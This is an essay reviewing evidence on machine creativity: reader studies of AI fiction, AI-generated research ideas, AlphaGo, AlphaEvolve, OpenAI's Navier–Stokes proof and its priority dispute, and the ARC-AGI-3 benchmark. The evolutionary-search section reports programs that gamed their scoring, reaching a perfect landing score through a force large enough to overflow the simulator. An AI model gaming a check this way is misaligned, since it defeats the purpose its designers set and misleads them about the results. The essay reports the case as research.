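Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied readers' responses to short fiction in *Bot or not*. In the published version, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, according to the Greek magazine LiFO's *Έρευνα*. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote three on similar themes. The researchers told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

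In a study that Time covered in August 2026, readers rated ChatGPT's stories as better and more absorbing than stories written by people. They also rated a story higher when they thought a person had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's stories that readers believed were written by people.

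In two further experiments, 905 adults read one story of each kind and guessed which was which. About 40% were right in one experiment and 52% in the other. The 40% result is too low to be explained by guessing, although Sears and Weisberg conclude that readers could not tell the difference. If about 450 people took part in that experiment, guessing would nearly always produce a result between roughly 45% and 55%. Those readers may have noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, perhaps because they assumed that the story they preferred was the human one. Holyoak describes the same mistake in a 2024 study of poetry, in which non-experts liked the simplicity of AI poems and often took them for human work.

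The study's weak point is its small number of stories. If the three human stories happened to be dull, recruiting another thousand readers would not make them more representative of human writing. The ratings also did not isolate originality. ChatGPT's prose may simply have been easier to read, as LiFO suggests. The experiment does show that ChatGPT can write a short story that ordinary readers enjoy at least as much as some human ones.

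### Trained writers and fine-tuned models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) set a harder standard by comparing AI with trained writers. They paid 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes $75 per excerpt to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt.

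The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) separately for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained the model to write each passage from its description. They left out the original passages that the writers and models were imitating, so that the models could not have memorised them.

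The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public judged pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. For each pair, a reader chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer in style to a passage by the real author.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one. When there are only two options, this squares the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the ratio is:

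odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

After the AI was fine-tuned, the trained writers preferred its excerpt for style about 74% of the time, or roughly three to one (an odds ratio of 8.16).

| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, on quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, on style | 29% | 74% |
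| General readers, on style | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers clearly preferred human work to that of the prompted models, but fine-tuning reversed their preference. They often agreed on which excerpt in a pair was better, sometimes the human one and sometimes the model's, so their 58% on quality doesn't mean that they found most pairs evenly matched. Their agreement score was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. General readers scored only 0.12. As a group they leaned towards the models, but one reader's choice was a poor guide to another's.

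This comes close to refuting Cropley's claim that language models cannot reach professional creativity, since people with professional training preferred a model's work to that of their peers. It doesn't fully refute the claim because they judged how well the excerpts were written, and the prompt had already specified what happened in them. The models also imitated an existing style. In Boden's terms, they explored a conceptual space that Han Kang or Rushdie had created. The human writers did the same, but they worked from 20 passages and whatever they had read before, while each fine-tuned model had trained on nearly everything the author had published.

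### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Unlike fiction, research ideas can be tested by carrying them out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared ideas from experts and a model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, to propose a project on one of seven topics. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the literature, generated thousands of ideas on each topic and ranked them. The team then used a language model to rewrite all the proposals in a similar style, so that the writing wouldn't reveal their source.

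Seventy-nine expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers', with averages of 5.64 and 4.84 on a ten-point scale. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility. The researchers may not have offered their best work, since most thought of their idea on the spot and, on average, ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. Only about 200 of the roughly 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

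In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers to carry out. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas then fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

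The first group of reviewers could judge whether a proposal sounded new but had to guess whether it would work. Carrying out the projects also tested effectiveness, and the model's ideas turned out to be worse than they had seemed as proposals. Both studies used a model from 2024, so they are poor evidence about today's models, some of which work as agents that carry out research themselves. But blind ratings of a newer model's untested ideas would still need to be checked by carrying out the projects.

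### How a label changes the rating

Hiding the source matters because people mark work down when they think a machine made it. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which readers gave poor ratings to stories labelled as AI work, even when a person had written them. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people found identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped write it. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes this penalty as very difficult to overcome. But the penalty varies between people. In the Villanova study, those with a more favourable view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as ChatGPT's.

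People's stated views of a story may differ from their behaviour. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human or AI-generated. They asked people to assess the story, then let them pay or work to finish reading it. ChatGPT had written the story (Abel and Johnson, *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*). People said they preferred human stories, but most invested the same time and money whichever label they saw.

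Whether the penalty is a bias depends on what the reader is rating. Holyoak compares a shoe with a footprint. Anything that protects a foot can be a shoe, but a mark that looks like a footprint isn't one unless a foot made it. If a poem is partly a record of what somebody felt, learning that nobody felt it is a good reason to value it less. That reasoning doesn't apply to the quality of the prose, because changing the author's name doesn't change the sentences.

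Removing the label does not always hide the source. In Chakrabarty's study, software called Pangram identified 97% of the prompted models' excerpts as AI-generated and only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. The higher Pangram scored a prompted model's excerpt for likely AI authorship, the less the trained writers liked it. They may have disliked clichés, which accounted for about 16% of this effect, or recognised the usual style of a chatbot and marked it down for that reason. Fine-tuning removed most signs of AI authorship, so the trained writers may have changed their minds because the writing was better, because its source was harder to recognise, or both.

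### Language models as judges

Lyu and colleagues also had six language models rate the 1,103 ideas that their three human evaluators had rated. The models were mostly small, fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The average of the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the human average, and the correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52.

The human evaluators did not agree closely with one another either, so these figures are better than they look. Given the evaluators' reliability, another person of the same kind would correlate with the panel at roughly √(0.45 × 0.71), or 0.57, and the best model was not far behind that. Models are therefore useful for sorting a large number of ideas, but a poor basis for deciding which of two good ones is more creative.

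Models and people also seem to judge creativity by different standards. Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge whether a product is creative. When Lyu and colleagues asked the models how important each one was, only 17 were clearly important on average. The models gave the most weight to novelty, little to feasibility, and even less to brand name, mass-market appeal and fashionability.

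To test whether this affected actual ratings, Lyu and colleagues described 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to 1,195 people and the same six models. Each person rated one product. Some saw only a description of what it did, while others also saw a sentence about a feature such as its brand or popularity. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average but changed the models' ratings by only 0.01. Sentences about fashionability and brand had the largest effects on people, at 0.33 and 0.29 points. For sentences about social approval and credibility, people and models did not differ significantly.

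A fashionable brand doesn't make a product more original, so in this case the models behaved more like the blind judges that consensual assessment requires. Lyu and colleagues say, however, that a company may want its judges to consider the market. Other labels do affect models' judgments. Haverals and Martin, in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), found that models, like people, mark down writing labelled as AI-generated. A researcher who uses a model as a judge should therefore hide the source from it too.

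### Why experts and lay readers disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what readers have already read. An image that surprises someone who seldom reads poetry can bore an editor who has seen it many times. GPT-5's rhyming couplets may have sounded like proper poetry to many people, but the younger of Holyoak's judges thought modern poets had largely abandoned the form. Experts also tend to enjoy complexity, while other readers may appreciate text that is easy to follow.

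Some faults show only across many works. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared the storytelling in human and AI fiction, leaving aside word choice and sentence structure. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, the study covered more than 50,000 AI stories and found that models over-explain their themes and favour tidy plots with a single thread. Human stories had more moral ambiguity and moved around more in time. A reader may like one tidy story, but an editor who reads 50 in a week will notice how alike they are and may hold it against the next one.

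Experts are not always right, however. MFA students may agree with one another partly because their programmes teach a particular idea of good writing. General readers are also better judges of what general readers enjoy. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text. The quiz is good evidence of popularity, but most of those readers were poorly placed to judge whether a passage contained anything new.

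Anyone who claims that a model is "as creative as a human" therefore needs to specify which human and who is judging. The public judged the prompted models' excerpts better than those of trained writers, but other trained writers judged the same model excerpts much worse. If the claim is about historical novelty, the experts' verdict should count for more, because they know more of what has already been written. There is no good reason to ignore the public if the claim is only about whether people value the result.

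## Discoveries and unexpected solutions produced by machines

Judging a mathematical proof or a Go program depends less on taste than judging a poem, because a proof either holds or fails and a program either wins or loses. These fields also allow a stricter test of historical novelty, because mathematicians and Go players keep good records of what people have already done. However, most of the evidence consists of single cases, and people tend to report the impressive ones.

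### Surprises from evolutionary search

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the researchers running them. In one, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, so that it could keep moving after being damaged. They used simulation to search for a good gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk with no feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

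Other searches exploited mistakes in the scoring. Robert Feldt's programs had to stop a landing aircraft with as little force as possible. Some earned a perfect score by applying a force that would have killed the pilot in a real landing, because the number was so large that it overflowed the simulator's memory and the simulator recorded it as zero.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran a search on physical hardware for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. One successful circuit generated no signal of its own. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified the signals it picked up from nearby computers.

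The elbow gait is exploratory because it was possible under the simulator's rules, though nobody had thought to look for it. The accidental radio is a better candidate for transformational creativity because it used something the researchers hadn't regarded as part of the problem. But Bundy's point about rugby applies here too, since radio signals were available from the start to someone who thinks of the board as a physical object in a room full of computers.

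The landing trick was original, and effective by the score Feldt had written, but useless for what he wanted, so whether it was creative depends on whose purposes count. In all these cases, people supplied the task and the scoring rule, and people recognised that the result was interesting. We can't tell from the collection how often evolutionary search produces interesting results, because researchers contributed their best stories and had no reason to write up the dull runs.

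### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players traditionally avoided this move because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016) reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

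Silver, Huang, Maddison and colleagues (2016) describe an earlier version of the program in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. It had one network that predicted what a strong human would play, trained on about 30 million positions from human games. A second network estimated who would win from a given position, and it learned from games that the program had played against itself. To choose a move, AlphaGo simulated many continuations, each time following the moves with the highest value of:

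Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the continuations already tried after a move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the first network's estimate of the probability that a human would play the move, N is the number of simulations from the position, and n is the number of those simulations that tried the move. The constant c was 5.

If a move has a P of 0.0001 and the program has not yet tried it, the second term after 100 simulations is 5 × 0.0001 × 10, or 0.005, so the search will probably ignore the move. After a million simulations, the term would be 0.5, which is enough for the search to try almost any move. If the continuations then go well, Q rises and the search keeps returning to the move. Human habit therefore affects which moves the search tries first, but the program chooses what to play based on the expected result.

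AlphaGo is a clear case of a system that learned from human examples and then departed from them. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing itself, without any human games, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. But self-play works well in Go because the rules determine who has won, so a program can learn from millions of games without a person judging them.

AlphaGo's move 37 earned its reputation from professionals who studied it afterwards. Winning the game doesn't prove that the move was good, and nobody can calculate the best move on a full-sized Go board. The novelty was exploratory because DeepMind chose the game and AlphaGo kept to its rules, although the move broke a convention that players had treated almost as a rule.

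Humans can find unlikely moves too. Lee won the fourth game after playing move 78, which AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. Both players found their unlikely moves by looking beyond the obvious candidates.

People have also learned from programs like this one. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals played better and made more novel moves.

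### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with evolutionary search. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user writes a working program, marks the parts that may change and supplies a second program that scores the results. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It draws an earlier program from a database, along with several others that may offer useful ideas.
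2. It puts them and their scores into a prompt, and Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it automatically.
4. It adds promising programs to the database, where later rounds can build on them.

The best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

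The saving of one multiplication compounds when large matrices are repeatedly split into blocks. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns can be split into a four-by-four grid of blocks five times in succession, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications Strassen's needs.

The 48 products came from a program that AlphaEvolve rewrote, not directly from Gemini. DeepMind began with a standard program that searches for such methods by adjusting numbers little by little. The successful version resulted from 15 successive changes, including changes to how it chose its starting values and penalised errors. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the products and comparing them with the right answer, without having to trust the system that found it.

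AlphaEvolve's result is new among methods that, like Strassen's, can be applied level by level. Abraham Waksman published a method in 1970 that takes only 46 multiplications, but it can't be applied this way because it relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which holds for numbers but generally not for matrix blocks. AlphaEvolve's result is a good example of exploratory creativity, since the rules for a valid method were fixed in advance. The rewriting of the search program was largely combinational.

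Novikov and colleagues also tested what each part contributed. Results were worse when they removed the evolutionary part and kept asking the models to improve the original program, and when they used only a smaller language model. Both the models' proposals and selection therefore contributed to the discovery. People chose the problem, wrote the starting program and decided what would count as better.

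They also reported that, across more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. These figures are more informative than the matrix result alone, but they apply only to problems whose answers a computer can score.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the equations give the fluid an infinite speed after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that a blowup can happen.

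For a fluid of constant density, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f an outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official problem has four routes to the prize. Two require a proof that smooth flows last for ever, and the other two require an example of a breakdown, with an outside force allowed.

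A blowup with a force is hard to construct because the problem requires the force to be smooth. Someone could pick a flow that speeds up without limit, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force, but the leftover normally becomes infinite too. To keep it smooth, the large terms in the equation have to cancel almost perfectly while the speed grows.

*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains the first half of OpenAI's solution, a spinning vortex that becomes more elongated as it shrinks towards a point. This flow satisfies the equations except for a large error in a ring-shaped region around its core.

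The second half removes the error with small, rapid ripples, which Lei and Ren call pulses in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). A ripple's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, whose average can be nonzero, just as cos x averages to zero over a full cycle while cos² x averages to ½. The proof sets the size and direction of the pulses so that the momentum they carry cancels the error in the vortex. Further rounds of correction shrink the smaller errors left over until only a smooth force remains. The speed still grows at least as fast as a constant times (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where t = 1 is the time of blowup and δ is a small positive number. Each time the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, this lower bound rises slightly more than tenfold.

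### What OpenAI's staff supplied

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, staff set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying that they "didn't expect it to solve any". According to OpenAI, the agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found it roughly 88 hours after the first agents started.

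Staff told some groups to look for a proof of smoothness and others to look for a breakdown. They also assigned easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. When about 100 agents produced a blowup for those equations, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them on. OpenAI says those ideas came from the agents, but people decided which problem was the most promising and when to share results, which is much of what the head of a laboratory does.

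The agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or nearly 800 million per page of the final 166-page manuscript. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the cost at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model less capable than the unreleased one, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. A successful check shows that the proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they meant to prove.

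### The dispute over priority

Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, credits two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with the idea of attacking the problem through the outside force. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, took up the approach with the help of language models. According to Scientific American, they made slow progress until 15 August, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations. They published the result the day before the announcement.

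Buckmaster pointed out that OpenAI began only after it heard about the pair's work, and that they had kept their drafts in Codex. He said he was not accusing anyone, but later told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI had known more than it admitted. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It acknowledged that the pair's result on the forced Euler problem came first, but initially said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI later said, after an internal investigation, that the pair's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this.

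The mathematics gives some evidence against simple copying. Lei and Ren distinguish between the two teams' methods, although Howlett describes them as similar and both use a smooth outside force. The Euler construction by Alpöge and Buckmaster builds ever finer layers of oscillation, each amplified by the flow constructed so far. OpenAI's proof starts with a collapsing vortex and uses pulses to supply momentum that the vortex lacks. OpenAI's own Euler result also differed in using no outside force.

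An idea could still have reached OpenAI without anyone copying a proof. OpenAI learned from the rumour that problems of this difficulty were within reach, which is useful to know when deciding where to spend millions of dollars. The agents presumably also had access to published papers on forced blowups. A human mathematician with the same help would still get credit for the proof, but would be expected to cite the papers and might acknowledge the rumour. The help does count against describing the proof as the work of a machine that had only the problem to go on.

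Lei and Ren trace other parts of the proof to earlier work. Mathematicians had long studied short waves carried along by a flow, and had used oscillations to produce a required average stress. The proof seems to be new in fitting these ideas together around a collapsing vortex whose own motion limits which ripples are possible. That makes it combinational and exploratory. It doesn't refute the claim that models cannot reach transformational creativity, because it didn't introduce a new kind of mathematics in the way Lobachevsky did, but very few human proofs do that either.

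### Whether anyone has learned from the proof

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, told NPR in September that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the manuscript doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

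Lei and Ren have since done some of that rewriting. They claim no original contribution, but Part I introduces a simpler model to explain how the core of the vortex works, and Part II removes some intermediate steps. The two parts of their readable version total more than 280 pages, which suggests that the original left much unexplained.

Other mathematicians have built on the result. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, proved that a blowup with the main features of OpenAI's vortex cannot occur if the force is zero near the singular point, or if it is real-analytic, meaning that its values in one small region determine it everywhere. So minor changes to OpenAI's construction can't produce a blowup without a force. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, used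 the solution as a building block to show that every smooth force has a force arbitrarily close to it, by a certain measure, that makes a fluid at rest blow up.

Maynard's complaint was fair when he made it but is less so now. It was also about explanation, which is different from discovery. A proof that nobody can follow may still be original and correct, so it can meet the standard definition of creativity. But mathematicians value proofs partly for the understanding they bring, and much of that value in OpenAI's proof came from the people who explained it.

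### Its standing in December 2026

The Lean code compiled as expected, and Gómez-Serrano told NPR mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct, but Constantin and colleagues said they did not claim to have verified it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled".

The Clay Mathematics Institute had still not awarded a prize in December because its rules did not yet allow it to. The institute considers a solution only after it has been in a suitable publication for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, says the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and acceptance that comes from understanding. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided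 on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, summarising a BBC report, adds that people have not yet verified the proof as confidently as a more recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The version without an outside force also remains open. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup of this kind. When Hindustan Times covered the paper, the two had not released a numerical data file that others would need to check a key step.

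### Who had the idea

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements could be true. Claude may have noticed something the group had missed or restated what the group had told it, and "helped to discover" could describe either.

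As with Boden's twelve-year-old, the credit depends on what Claude had already encountered. To assign it, an outsider would need to see everything the scientists gave Claude and everything it wrote back. Better still, researchers could give the same model only what was public before the project, run it many times and count how often it proposed the enzyme system, then repeat the test with the Copenhagen findings added. If the model proposed the system only when given the findings, the group had supplied something essential, though the model might still have taken the last step.

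The proof of the Riemann hypothesis divided the work between human and machine differently. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge as saying that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Port's Estonian commentary, *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, also credits Alpöge with the original strategy and Claude with several surprising and crucial later steps.

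Alpöge's account is more useful than a bare claim that an AI solved the problem, because it separates his contributions from Claude's. He works for Anthropic, which has an interest in how much credit Claude gets, and his memory of six intense weeks may not be exact. But he also gave Claude credit that he might have kept. If he is right, he provided the sense of direction, and Claude contributed ideas that an able mathematician could not have supplied himself.

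### Counting the failures

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* says the release covers 377 problems in fields from number theory to topology. Many results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors.

Buckmaster told reporters that the release had wiped out whole research programmes. If he is right, mathematicians cared about the problems, which is some evidence that the results were valuable. The release is also relevant to the view of Pearson and colleagues that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, because hundreds of correct proofs could not be a fluke, as one famous proof could. The proofs alone do not give a success rate, however, because that also depends on how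 many problems the model attempted.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, provides such a number for a different model. It gave GPT-6 Astra a fixed budget for each of 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two, or about 3%. If these problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 0.4% to 10%. This result is weak evidence about the stronger unreleased model or what Astra could do with a bigger budget, but it gives a much more balanced picture than two announcements of solved problems would.

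Three per cent may be a better result than it sounds. The 68 problems were on the list because people had not solved them, so a typical mathematician given a week for each might well solve none. Reports of human successes are also selective. Mathematicians rarely publish failed approaches, and histories of science describe the people whose ideas worked.

If a lab tried 1,000 problems, solved 30 and reported only those 30 discoveries, readers might think the model almost never fails. Even if failures go unreported, one good case is enough to refute the claim that no machine makes historically new discoveries. But showing that machines are more creative than mathematicians requires comparing how both do on the same problems with comparable resources.

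Selection can also make a machine appear to have discovered something it did not. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that solved them. The literature search was useful and the answers were correct, but they were not historically new. A Lean check would not have caught the mistake, because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether it has already been published.

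### Whether vast search counts against creativity

Even with 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, blind search would come nowhere near guaranteeing a discovery. A program that looked for a 48-multiplication method by trying every possibility, using only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, would have to fill in 2,304 coefficients, because each of the 48 products needs 16 for each of the two matrices and 16 for the answer. There are 3²³⁰⁴ ways to do this, or about 10¹⁰⁹⁹. No computer could try more than a negligible fraction of them, so a system that succeeds must be very good at choosing where to look.

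The size of a search still matters when comparing degrees of creativity. A person who reaches an idea after ten attempts has shown better judgement than a system that reaches it after a million. But a fair comparison would have to count the attempts of everyone who worked on the problem. Mathematicians worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 90 years, and nobody would give less credit to whoever finally succeeded because of all those failed attempts.

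Large searches also make it harder to say who or what was creative. Any one of the 10,000 agents may have contributed very little, and the important ideas passed between groups with help from staff. It makes more sense to credit the whole system, including the people, as historians often do with a large physics experiment. The system then partly meets the agency condition, because the people in it had intentions, but this doesn't show whether the agents could have met it alone.

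People chose the problem in each of these cases. DeepMind picked Go and matrix multiplication, and OpenAI staff moved their agents from the Riemann hypothesis to something else. Choosing a good problem is a large part of creative work in mathematics, and Erdős is famous partly for the problems he posed. If a machine posed its own problem and mathematicians wanted to work on it, that would be a kind of evidence for machine creativity that proofs of other people's conjectures cannot provide.

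## How machines handle unfamiliar problems and plan ahead

AlphaGo was given the rules of Go before it played Lee Sedol, and OpenAI's agents were given the exact statement about fluids they had to prove. A harder test would require the solver to work out the rules and the goal itself. The problem would also have to be new to the solver, because a language model trained on most of the public web may be reproducing an answer from its training data when it seems to be inventing one.

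### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded. The earlier ARC tests were static puzzles in which the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a sign that models had become too familiar with these puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as numbers and correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not.

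A game in ARC-AGI-3 works like this:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, with no explanation of what the shapes are or what to do with them.
2. The player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, depending on what the game allows.
3. The game shows the result. Nothing else happens until the player acts again, so fast reflexes don't help.
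4. If the player reaches the winning arrangement, the level ends and a harder one begins, which usually combines things the player has already had to discover.

A model receives a short prompt stating that it is playing a game and should try to win. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". They rely on ideas nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist, fall and bump into one another.

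The designers also tried to make luck and memory less useful. Except on the easy opening levels, a player pressing keys at random should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. They published only 25 of the games and deliberately made the other 110 harder and unlike the public ones.

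### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score depends on how many moves a player needs on first meeting a game. For each completed level it is:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the AI made. If people need 20 moves and the AI needs 40, the AI scores (20/40)², or 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline, when finishing the level would score 4%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating people.

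Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many moves as people on the third level, its score drops to (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%.

Humans solve 100% of the games in the sense that somebody can solve each one without training, but a typical person may not solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline h is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level, and leaves out those who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

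The score counts only moves made in the game, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them and consider hundreds of possible moves without lowering its score. This favours a player that learns how the game behaves and then plans over one that keeps trying things to see what happens. It also means the score doesn't reflect how much computation the thinking takes.

### Scores from March to September 2026

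When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, however, ARC Prize reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

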